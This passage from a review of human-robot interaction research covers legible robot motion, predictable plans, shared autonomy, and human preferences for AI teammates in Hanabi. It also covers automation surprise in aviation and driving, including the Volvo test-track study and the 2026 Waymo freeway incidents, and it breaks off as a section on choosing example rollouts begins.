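For each possible goal, the formula compares the best route overall with the best route that starts the way the robot did. If the robot's start is a wasteful way to reach a goal, that goal becomes less likely. A path is legible if the formula assigns a high probability to the robot's real goal, and the legibility score gives more weight to the early part of the motion.

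A robot hand starts at the edge of a table, with two cups 50 centimetres further in. The blue cup is 10 centimetres to the right of the hand's starting point and the red cup is 10 centimetres to the left. The robot's goal is the blue cup, but an observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal. The cost of a path is its length in centimetres.

The direct route to either cup is 51.0 centimetres long. When the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward along the direct route to the blue cup, it has also moved 2 centimetres to the right. Going to the red cup from there would make the whole route at least 52.0 centimetres, about one more than necessary. That makes the red cup exp(−0.97) = 0.38 times as likely as the blue one, so the observer gives the blue cup a probability of 1/1.38, or 72%. The table compares this with two paths that swing out further before turning towards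 the cup.

| Position after moving 10 cm forward | Extra length of the whole path | Probability of the path, relative to the direct one | Observer's probability for the blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm to the right (direct) | none | 1 | 72% |
| 6 cm to the right | 0.9 cm | 0.42 | 95% |
| 15 cm to the right | 7.3 cm | 0.0006 | 99.9% |

An observer who knew that the robot was reaching for the blue cup would expect it to take the direct path, so that path is the most predictable. But anyone else would have to guess which cup it was reaching for. Swinging out by a few centimetres makes the motion less predictable but more legible. The conflict between predictability and legibility matters only when the goals lie in similar directions. If the red cup were at the far left of the table, the direct path to the blue one would show the robot's goal almost at once.

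### How far can a robot exaggerate?

This formula assumes that the hand is heading for one of the two cups, so it predicts that more exaggeration always helps. But an observer who sees the hand veer 15 centimetres to the right may conclude that the robot is reaching for something else.

Dragan tested this by having the robot exaggerate its motion, straying from the efficient path by one of seven amounts, from none to extreme. The 297 people whose answers counted each watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores rose with moderate exaggeration and then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 other people all saw the first half of a motion. Those who saw moderate exaggeration were right more often, and more confident, than those who saw none or the extreme kind. Those who saw extreme exaggeration were more inclined to believe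 that the robot was going for neither object. Dragan therefore limits how far the robot may stray from the efficient path.

Legible motion also has to suit the observer. A swing to the right is easy to see from across the table but much harder to read from beside the robot. Observers also disagree about what counts as normal. The 2013 experiment used a moving dot, a person and HERB, the two-armed robot from the familiarisation study, and found that people differed in how they expected HERB to reach.

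### Making tea with a robot

These studies asked people to watch and guess. In 2015 Dragan and colleagues published an experiment, described in detail in the thesis, that measured what happens when people have to act on their guesses. Eighteen people filled tea orders with HERB. For each order, the robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to gather the ingredients that went with that colour. Participants could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

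Each participant did the task three times, once with each kind of robot motion. Functional motion got the hand to the cup without hitting anything but could take an indirect path. Predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion exaggerated the direction of the cup. Every reach took the same time. The third of the four orders in each round was the main test, because two cups stood close together at the back and the participant couldn't know in advance which one the robot would take.

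On that order, participants identified the cup significantly sooner with predictable than with functional motion. They identified it 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference, as the formula implies.

Legible motion had less of an advantage in the total time to finish the order. Participants took significantly longer with functional motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference between predictable and legible motion could have been due to chance. Fifteen of the 18 did finish sooner with legible motion, so there was probably a small gain. Videos showed that some participants guessed the cup early and started before they were quite sure, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had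 saved.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. By then the robot was using functional motion, which was erratic and the hardest to read, but this participant was almost as quick as anyone could be because they already knew the goal. This is only an anecdote about one person, but it fits the idea that uncertainty about the goal slows people down.

The experiment's design favoured the robot's better motions. The functional planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set to represent cases where a path misleads people by accident. The result shows that misleading motion slows people down, but not how often an ordinary planner produces it. Dragan also points out that the task had only four orders a round, and that over a longer time people would adapt to the robot and need the exaggeration less.

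Participants rated the functional motion lower on every scale, including fluency, trust, safety and the robot's ability. Legible motion tended to be rated higher than predictable motion, but the difference was not significant, although 12 of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall. Few people seemed frightened of the functional motion. Some leaned back or curved around the arm, but most kept working while it moved. They complained mainly that it was hard to coordinate with, and one called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up.

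People also misjudged why the legible motion suited them. They tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable (efficient) motion, and some described it as direct or efficient. Some wrongly thought that the efficient motion had first headed for the other cup. In a separate study, 70% of people who only watched recognised the efficient motion as the more predictable one. It seems that when a motion made the work easier, people decided afterwards that they would have expected it. This is another reason not to treat people's ratings of a robot's predictability as a measure of their mental model.

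### Plans whose first steps show the rest

The shopkeeper may know the robot's goal but not the order of its steps. A robot that has to fetch five boxes could collect them in 120 different orders, and a person who wants to work around it needs to know which order it will follow.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on robots and other AI systems that plan, measures how predictable the start of a plan is by counting the ways the robot could still finish, with fewer ways giving a higher score. If starting with one box leaves the robot three likely orders for the rest, and starting with another leaves only one, the second start is three times as predictable.

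Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, use a finer measure that gives more weight to efficient ways of finishing. They call a plan *t*-predictable to the extent that someone who knows the overall goal and has seen the first *t* actions can infer the rest:

*t*-predictability = P(remaining actions | starting point, goal, first *t* actions)

With *t* = 0, this is how easily someone could guess the whole plan in advance, and the most efficient plan scores best. With *t* = 1, a slightly less efficient plan may score higher. In one of their examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5 and makes target 4 the obvious next stop, but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, nearly everyone can see that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

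Legible motion reveals a goal the robot already has. Here the robot instead chooses the whole plan, including its ending, so that people who see the start can easily guess the ending.

In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit none, one or two of their targets and predicted the order of the rest. Each person saw three robots, which had planned for observers who would see zero, one and two actions respectively. People predicted most accurately when they saw the number of actions the robot had planned for, although after two actions the robots that had planned for one and for two were about equally easy to predict. Across layouts, the formula's estimates of how often people would be right had a correlation of 0.87 with how often they were.

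People's preferences didn't always match how well they could predict the robot. After seeing two targets, participants liked the robot that had planned for two no better than the one that had planned for one, because many found the two-target planner's opening moves confusing or frustrating. Some found this robot easy to predict, but others called it "misleading" or mentioned its "weird starting points". Fisac and colleagues suggest that a robot should balance the predictability of its first moves against that of its later ones.

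They then tested whether better predictions led to better teamwork. Fourteen people used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot, while a larger robot moved by itself between five power sources projected on the floor. To succeed, the participant had to reach the third, fourth and fifth sources before the large robot did. Participants succeeded significantly more often, and were better at guessing the large robot's order, when its first move made the rest of its route clear than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 preferred the clearer robot.

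In this experiment, moving unexpectedly improved the result. A robot that goes to the "wrong" target first surprises its partner once, while there is still time to adjust, and is then easy to predict. The shortest route starts as people expect but leaves them uncertain when they have to commit. Dragan gives an example from a driving simulator, in which a self-driving car reaches a crossroads at the same time as a human driver and begins to back up. Few drivers would expect this, but it signals that the other driver should go first.

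### Letting the robot replan

A robot can also make wrong predictions less disruptive by adjusting when the person does something it hasn't planned for. Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 people shared the job of visiting a set of targets with a simulated robot. One version of the robot worked out the best plan for both of them at the start and stuck to its own part, so a person with a different plan had to change it. Another version recalculated after every target the person reached. Teams finished significantly faster with this version, and people preferred it, especially at the beginning. A third version did better still by guessing the person's next target from their movements and replanning before they arrived.

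In this experiment, the benefits of the robot changing its plan outweighed any loss of predictability, perhaps because it always responded to something the person had just done, so its changes made sense to them. The shopkeeper might find an arm harder to predict if it turned back halfway to a box for no visible reason.

A person and a robot can also control the same arm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms for people with motor impairments, who steer with a joystick while the robot estimates what they want and helps them reach it. Suppose a user wants a tissue that is near a cup. The robot has identified the goal and moves efficiently towards the tissue, but the same movement would also lead to the cup, so the user can't tell that the robot has the right goal and keeps steering when they could let go. If the robot has estimated the goal wrongly,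 the user won't notice until the arm clearly turns away from the tissue, and then has to steer it back.

Liu and colleagues make the arm choose movements that distinguish the likely goal from the others. The program scores each possible movement by dividing how likely a user would be to make it if they wanted the likely goal by how likely they would be to make it if they wanted the most easily confused alternative, then taking the logarithm. In the example of the two cups, the direct start scores 0.97 and the one that swings out by 6 centimetres scores 2.88. The arm weighs this score against how close the movement brings it to the goal. It also takes more control as it gets closer to the goal and more certain of its estimate. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm finishes alone.

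In tests with 20 people in a simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's estimate significantly better and steered less than with ordinary assistance. The method should help even when the robot is wrong. A user who wants the tissue and sees the arm swing distinctly towards the cup is surprised, but notices the mistake sooner and can correct it with little effort.

### Robots that learn how to move

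The robots in the tea and power-source experiments planned their motion using an explicit formula that scored possible movements, so engineers could add legibility to the formula. A robot that has learned to move from recorded demonstrations has no such formula. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) adds legibility to a common type of learned controller, the diffusion policy, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. The researchers leave the trained policy unchanged and add a small network that steers it towards either legible or efficient motion. Another component checks how ambiguous the scene is and turns on the legible style only when the robot's goal isn't already obvious.

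In tests on handling objects and on navigation, the method made motion more legible in ambiguous scenes and kept it efficient in the others. Similarly, exaggeration in the tea experiment helped only when the cups were close together. But a learned robot's motion doesn't necessarily save a colleague time because a formula rates it as legible. In the tea experiment, a large gain in legibility led to only a small gain in time saved.

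A robot can also move clearly and then fail unexpectedly. When an arm swings distinctly towards the blue cup, its human partner can tell which cup it is reaching for, but not whether it will knock the cup over. If it does, the partner has to replan, however clear the reach was.

### Speed, pace and discomfort

Research on industrial robots measures how people feel beside them more often than how much work those people get done. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, reports that faster movement, more dominant movement and unpredictability can each lower trust or raise anxiety. It adds that designers should not simply aim for the highest trust and the lowest anxiety, because either extreme can lead people to behave in unintended ways. For example, a worker who feels no anxiety may stand too close to the robot.

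*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, another systematic review, describes a study in which people showed more signs of stress when they worked one metre from the robot than when they worked one and a half or two metres away. In other studies, an arm moving at a metre per second raised bodily signs of stress, such as the skin's electrical conductance. Stress fell when workers could change the robot's speed themselves. That could be because they had slowed it down, knew how fast it would move, or liked being in control.

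Speed and predictability are hard to separate in a working factory. Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013) built a virtual-reality simulation to study both. So few companies had people working alongside robots at the time that there were no studies from industry. *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* described the evidence on how to set up these workplaces as inconclusive. People also seem to notice how a robot changes speed. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), participants preferred a large industrial robot that slowed gradually as it approached them to one that came in faster and braked abruptly.

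People can be more comfortable but less productive with a slower robot, even when nothing it does surprises them. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, people assembled patterns of tiles with a robot. At the slow pace, they had to wait for the robot to choose a tile before they could pick their own. At the fast pace, the robot worked one step ahead, so its next tile was already on the table. The arm moved at the same speed at both paces. People found the slow pace less mentally demanding and felt less hurried, but each tile took longer. Measuring only workload or only output would have hidden this trade-off.

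### Can people dislike a partner without doing worse?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to stack cards in order by colour, and the team can score up to 25 points. Players may tell each other about their cards only through a limited number of hints, so they rely on working out why a partner gave a particular hint or threw away a particular card.

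For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and keeping those that led to higher scores. Its training aimed to make it work with partners it had never met. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

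No difference was found between scores with SmartBot and scores with Other-Play, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

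The 19 people who called themselves experienced disliked Other-Play much more than the 10 novices did, though both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise typical situations and respond from memory, which doesn't work when a partner's moves don't fit those situations. Their mental workload was no higher with Other-Play, but comments suggested that this was often because people got frustrated and gave up on cooperating.

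This is only tentative evidence that surprise makes people uncomfortable without lowering performance. With 29 people and scores that vary a lot from game to game, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The two programs may also differ in skill. In earlier tests, Other-Play averaged 24.1 points when it played with a copy of itself and SmartBot averaged 23.0, so a stronger player may have made up for the points that people lost by misreading it. Hanabi also has no equivalent of reaching for the wrong padding. A confused player can stop and think, and the score doesn't measure how long they took.

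Severe misunderstanding does lower the score. An earlier learned program called SAD averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself but only 3.0 with other AI partners it had not trained with. Programs that practise only with themselves tend to develop private codes, for example using a hint about colour to mean "throw away your fifth card". A partner who doesn't know the code takes the hint literally and plays the wrong card. The scores come from different published tests, which did not all use the same conditions, but those differences can't explain a 21-point drop.

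In a larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight programs and rated them as teammates. People's scores with a program predicted their ratings of it only weakly. The correlation was 0.20, excluding a program that played at random, which means score accounts for about 4% of the differences between ratings. One of the six questions that made up the rating asked whether the program was predictable, so the rating partly measured surprise.

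Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the program already knew the card wouldn't fit, which is a bad move whatever the partner does. People therefore seemed to object to moves that looked plainly irrational, and very few were enough to annoy them. The researchers calculate that a program's rating would drop by 9 points out of 35 if, in one more of every hundred moves, it threw away a card it knew to be playable. That figure goes well beyond the data, because the programs, apart from the random one, differed by no more than half a move in a hundred.

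People don't dislike learned partners as such. In the 2025 study, some of the highest ratings went to programs trained with a method called off-belief learning. The simplest of these interprets each move only by what it reveals about the cards, without private codes, and the others build on it. Other-Play and SmartBot got similar ratings, whereas players in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. This may be because most of the 2021 players were experienced. The novices among them also rated the two programs alike.

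Some moves look irrational only because the observer can't see far enough ahead. Siu and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. People took it for a mistake until it turned out to have decided the game. They suggest that developers of a cooperative program should either train such moves out of it or explain them to its partners beforehand. Training the moves out gives up whatever they would have gained. Explaining them takes time, which card players have but a shopkeeper beside a moving arm may not.

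## Why does familiar automation still surprise pilots and drivers?

Airline pilots train on their aircraft and fly them for years, so they have far more experience with the automation than the shopkeeper has with the robot arm, but the automation still surprises them. An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. Much of the research on these surprises comes from aviation and driving, where people have supervised partly automatic machines for decades.

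### What is it doing now?

In the 1980s airlines began flying aircraft whose computers could steer, climb and set engine power for most of a flight. Pilots in these cockpits kept asking three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots worked with the new systems, traced many of the surprises to modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it responds to its controls. An aircraft can change mode without a direct command, for example when it reaches a chosen altitude, and a pilot who misses the change goes on predicting from the old mode. The title of Sarter and Woods's 1995 paper begins with a question, *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*

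Mistaking which mode an automated system is in, called mode confusion, can be fatal. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to keep the aircraft from slowing too much on its approach to San Francisco. But the autothrottle had entered a mode in which it did not control speed. The aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway, and three people died. US investigators found that the complexity of the autothrottle and related systems had made such an error more likely. In 2024 the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank. An official inquiry found that this happened because the crew had not realised that the autopilot was on.

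*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes three conditions behind these events: the automation acts without an immediate command from a person, the person's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. On the Asiana flight, the autothrottle changed mode as a side effect of something the pilot had done, the pilot didn't expect this, and the main sign of the change was a short label on a display.

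### Three surprises a year

To find out how common this is on ordinary flights, de Boer and Hurts (*Automation surprise*, 2017) used a questionnaire to ask 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Half of the pilots had flown more than 7,500 hours.

Pilots experienced about three surprises a year each, or about one in every hundred flights, since they typically flew 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% put the aircraft into a state it should not have been in, and only one damaged it. De Boer and Hurts estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

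One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one. If the autopilot is following the programmed route, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew exactly why this happens but wrote, "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". So a person can have an accurate mental model and still fail to apply it in time.

The survey relied on the memories of volunteers, who may have had more surprises than other pilots. It also could not count mode changes that pilots never noticed, or include pilots who died in accidents caused by being in the wrong mode. The figure of three a year is therefore better evidence of how often pilots notice that the aircraft is in the wrong mode than of how often this happens.

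### Searching for disagreement

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to look for such mismatches before anyone flies the aircraft. Their method, which they described in work for NASA around 2000, starts with the machine's behaviour, the user's task, what the interface shows, and what the user knows about the machine, for instance from the manual. The analyst draws the machine and the user's model of it as two state diagrams, with a box for each mode and an arrow for each event that changes the mode. The analyst then starts both diagrams in the same mode, applies the same events to each, and looks for any point where they differ in a way that matters for the task.

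Suppose a car has a steering system with two modes, on and off, and a button that switches between them. The system also turns itself off whenever its camera loses sight of the lane markings, but the manual doesn't mention this and the car gives no signal. So the driver's diagram has an arrow for the button but none for the markings. The table follows the driver's diagram and the car's through every combination.

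| Car's mode / driver's belief | After the driver presses the button | After the markings fade |
|---|---|---|
| off / off | on / on | off / off |
| on / on | off / off | **off / on** |
| **off / on** | **on / off** | **off / on** |
| **on / off** | **off / on** | off / off |

In the bold pairs, the driver's belief doesn't match what the car is doing, and a driver can reach both pairs. Someone who turns the system on and then drives onto a worn stretch of road believes the car is steering when nobody is. If they press the button to turn the system off and take over, they turn it on instead, and the car starts steering against them. Every later press leaves their belief wrong, unless faded markings happen to turn the system off while they believe it is off.

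Stating in the manual that the system sometimes turns itself off wouldn't solve this, because the driver still couldn't tell when it had done so. The driver needs both that knowledge and a signal, such as a chime, when the system turns off. They can then add an arrow from the chime to "off", and the two diagrams will agree after every event.

The search can also find smaller faults, such as a mode change that the user could make but doesn't know about, or one that the manual describes but the machine won't carry out. Two modes are easy to check by hand, but ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 machine states. If the user's model has as many states, there are more than a million pairs of machine state and user-model state to check, which a computer can still do. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* reviews this kind of analysis,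 which can prove that a suitably simplified model of a system has or lacks some property. The proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate in the relevant respects.

The method also assumes a perfect user, who remembers the whole diagram and never misses a chime. Even this user can end up with a false belief if a design fails the test, and real users may still make mistakes with a design that passes. They also have to cope with controls that have two functions. Some Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* had trouble with the small turn of the wheel that shows their hands are on it, because turning too hard returned the steering to them. "It's very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot," one said.

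### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators are often badly prepared to step in. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator also has to watch the automation for long periods, which is tiring, and gets little practice at the work it has taken over. An operator who acts only in rare emergencies therefore needs more training than one who does the job every day.

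An operator who has only been monitoring automation knows less about the current situation and may have lost some of the skill needed to deal with it. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. In an analysis of 18 studies, more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

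Better automation can still be safer overall, even if it makes drivers much worse at stepping in. Suppose a car meets an obstacle it can't handle 15 times a year, and its practised driver fails to react 1% of the time, causing 0.15 crashes a year. A better car meets such an obstacle only about once in seven years, but its unpractised driver fails to react 28% of the time, causing about 0.04 crashes a year. The first car would be safer only if its driver missed fewer than about one obstacle in 360. Attentive drivers may well be that good, so whether a particular improvement helps depends on numbers that carmakers rarely know in advance.

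### Crashing with eyes on the road

The 28% comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a series of experiments in which 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed automated driving, supervised a car that drove itself around a test track. The car followed another at up to 70 kilometres an hour and made almost no mistakes. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching it.

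The first 30 participants heard only that the car could drive the whole route and that they should supervise it. Many soon stopped watching the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, the longest for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself. Six people steered, only one of them before the car started to brake.

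The researchers then tried to fix this, with automatic braking for the obstacle turned off. A second group of 16 read a two-page manual, which stressed that the driver was responsible, and received a warning whenever they looked away for too long. The last 60 also attended a half-hour class, most of them some days before the drive. It taught them that the car could not detect objects on the road, and a video explained that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

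| What drivers received | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The reminders got drivers to watch the road much more and hold the wheel when asked, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle. Seven of the nine who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the class.

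Drivers who crashed mostly said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it wasn't going to act. One said they had been about to steer round the bag but thought the car would do it. On a seven-point scale, trust in the car to handle the situation averaged 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among the others. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have picked a number that explained what they had just done.

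A warning to look at the road can help an inattentive driver see an obstacle, but it doesn't help a driver who sees the obstacle and wrongly expects the car to brake. Waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up the time needed to act. If a car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour is three seconds from an obstacle, it is about 58 metres away. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 43 metres to stop, which leaves about 15 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for waiting. Steering round the obstacle allows only a little longer.

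The experiment doesn't completely separate the two causes. Among the last 60 drivers, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash, so inattention probably played a part in some of the crashes. It can't explain the other ten, or the five crashes in the other group, which had 16 drivers, because those who crashed were looking ahead throughout the final five seconds.

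The setting may also have made people less careful. They were on an empty test track with two of the researchers' colleagues in the car, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Some reasoned that a controlled test would not let them hit anything dangerous. In the group of 16, two of the five who hit the bag said they had decided not to act. The share of drivers who would crash on a real road is probably different, and Victor and colleagues say nobody can calculate it from these results.

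### How a good record misleads

Thirty minutes of faultless driving by the car seems to have outweighed what the class had taught. One driver trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". But the drive had no obstacles until the last moment, so the driver had no evidence of how the car would handle one.

The counting method for updating beliefs shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose that after the class a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the car would avoid a bag in the road, a belief worth 2 successes in 10 imaginary trials. The car then takes 200 bends and changes of speed without an error. If the driver counts each of these as a success at the same general skill, the estimate rises to (2 + 200) / (10 + 200) = 96%. If they count only a tenth of them, it still rises to 22/30, or 73%. A driver who kept obstacles separate from bends would stay at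 20%. For the drivers studied by Beggiato and Krems, the warnings faded because nothing reminded them, but here many irrelevant successes may have outweighed the warning.

Even a failure may not correct the expectation. For the group of 16, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six people did nothing, and after 8 to 18 seconds the car steered back by itself. Those six may have taken this as further evidence that the car corrects its own errors. Victor and colleagues suggest that people either regained their trust within 15 minutes or did not connect the drift with how the car would respond to a bag in the road.

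Later driver-assistance systems let people take their hands off the wheel but still require them to supervise, an arrangement engineers call Level 2. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers using such a system responded to three developing hazards later than manual drivers did, and with less time left before a collision. Manual drivers mostly acted before a hazard had fully developed. The researchers also compared when drivers first looked at a pedestrian approaching from the left. Automation made a difference only when the pedestrian didn't step out, and they suspect that difference was due to chance. This fits the test-track results, because drivers using the automation apparently saw the pedestrian about as soon as manual drivers did but acted later.

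### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's taxis have no driver who could misjudge the automation, but they still surprise passengers, police officers and road workers. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

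Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and Waymo has a strong safety record. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). In an independent analysis covering about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough for the police to record per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

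But the record contains little evidence about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to California passengers only in November 2025, and Turnbull (2026) notes in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data* that the company's comparison mainly covers ordinary streets. Anyone who used the 82% to predict how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane made the same mistake as the drivers on the test track, though with more data. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

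A passenger would have had almost no chance to learn about the problem from experience. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, so there was roughly one incident per 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, since many rides don't use a freeway, but even a daily commuter would probably never see an incident.

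The failures are also hard to predict from how people drive. Andrew Hawkins, a transport journalist interviewed for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026), said that most human drivers would have had no trouble with these situations. In an earlier crash, in May 2026, a police officer signalled one of the cars to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove into another vehicle. A human driver who loses sight of an officer still remembers the signal. Jacobs mentions that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, although the cars' laser and radar sensors don't need light.

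Waymo's support staff work remotely and help when the car requests it, so they are even further out of the loop than a driver behind the wheel. Hawkins points out that the communication delay matters much more on a freeway, where a car at 70 miles an hour covers 31 metres every second. Remote staff also can't help with a closure that the car hasn't detected as a problem. In May, a Waymo sped up through a construction zone with police behind it. The passengers could see what was wrong, but the car's driving didn't depend on them. One of them told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

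### Who is to blame for a surprise?

Researchers disagree about what to fix. Some look for the cause in the operator. In a model that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published in 2010, long periods of good performance make people trust the automation too much, so they check it less and miss signs of trouble. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested making users more resistant to these effects, which training might do. Others look for the cause in the whole system. They say modern automation is too complex, and its feedback too weak, for anyone to keep an accurate model of it in every situation, and that calling operators complacent blames them without explaining anything. Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote *Models of Automation Surprise*, is a leading advocate of this view.

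De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch pilots' answers to compare the two. They took their second set of predictions from a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which people keep fitting what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large.

| Question | If operators trust too much | If operators can't follow a complex system | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall after a surprise? | It may fall considerably | Not necessarily | Unchanged for 59%, and much lower for 9% |
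| Who notices the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot, in 89% of cases |
| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | Too much trust 12%, poor awareness 8%, lack of knowledge 19%, malfunction 63% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers support the view that complexity is to blame. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Pilots with thousands of hours on an aircraft have good reason not to change their minds after one odd event, whatever caused it. The survey could not include problems that nobody noticed, which are the ones that too much trust would produce. Few people would describe themselves as complacent, even anonymously. De Boer and Dekker also count the 63% who blamed a malfunction as evidence that pilots misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but it contradicts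 the pilots' own explanation.

Other evidence suggests that training helps but is not enough. Airbus A350 pilots learn to fly manually first, then practise the same tasks with more and more automation, which should give them a better idea of what the automation is doing. But in 2013 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, concluded that training had not eliminated errors with flight computers, because the systems are so complex. The state diagrams show how such errors can happen despite training. If the steering system turns itself off without a signal, even drivers who know the manual by heart will misjudge whether it is on, and it is a mistake to blame them. Where a design passes Degani and Heymann's test and people still make errors, it makes more sense to look at what they remembered and noticed.

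Even Waymo's engineers could not fully predict how its cars would behave. They changed the software after similar incidents in May, but the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Nobody can draw a complete state diagram for a car that reacts to whatever its cameras pick up. If the engineers can't say in advance which closures the car will recognise, no course could teach that to a passenger or a road worker.

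Complexity can't fully explain the surprise either. The drivers on Volvo's test track needed to know only one rule, that the car would not stop for things lying in the road. The class taught this rule to 60 of them, and 16 of those 60 still crashed. Knowing the rule was not enough when half an hour of smooth driving had led them to expect the car to stop and they had three seconds to decide.

Victor and colleagues think carmakers can solve this problem by building either cars that never rely on the driver, as Waymo is attempting, or cars that make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The second kind might, for example, make the driver share the steering all the time. Drivers would rest less in such a car, but they would have less reason to wait for it to act.

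## Can chosen examples teach people to predict a robot?

The drivers on Volvo's test track might have learned more from a ten-second clip of the car hitting a rubbish bag than they did from half an hour of faultless driving. People who watch the delivery robot from a window may also learn little, because it mostly rolls along dry pavement.

Researchers have therefore tried choosing the rollouts that people see. Some pick moments when a wrong move would have serious consequences for the robot. Others pick the rollouts that would correct the most misconceptions people have about its reward function.

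### Moments when the choice matters

A program can find costly moments if it knows how good each action is. Robots that learn by trial and error often estimate this as a Q-value, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes an action now and follows its policy afterwards. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use Q-values to score every state:

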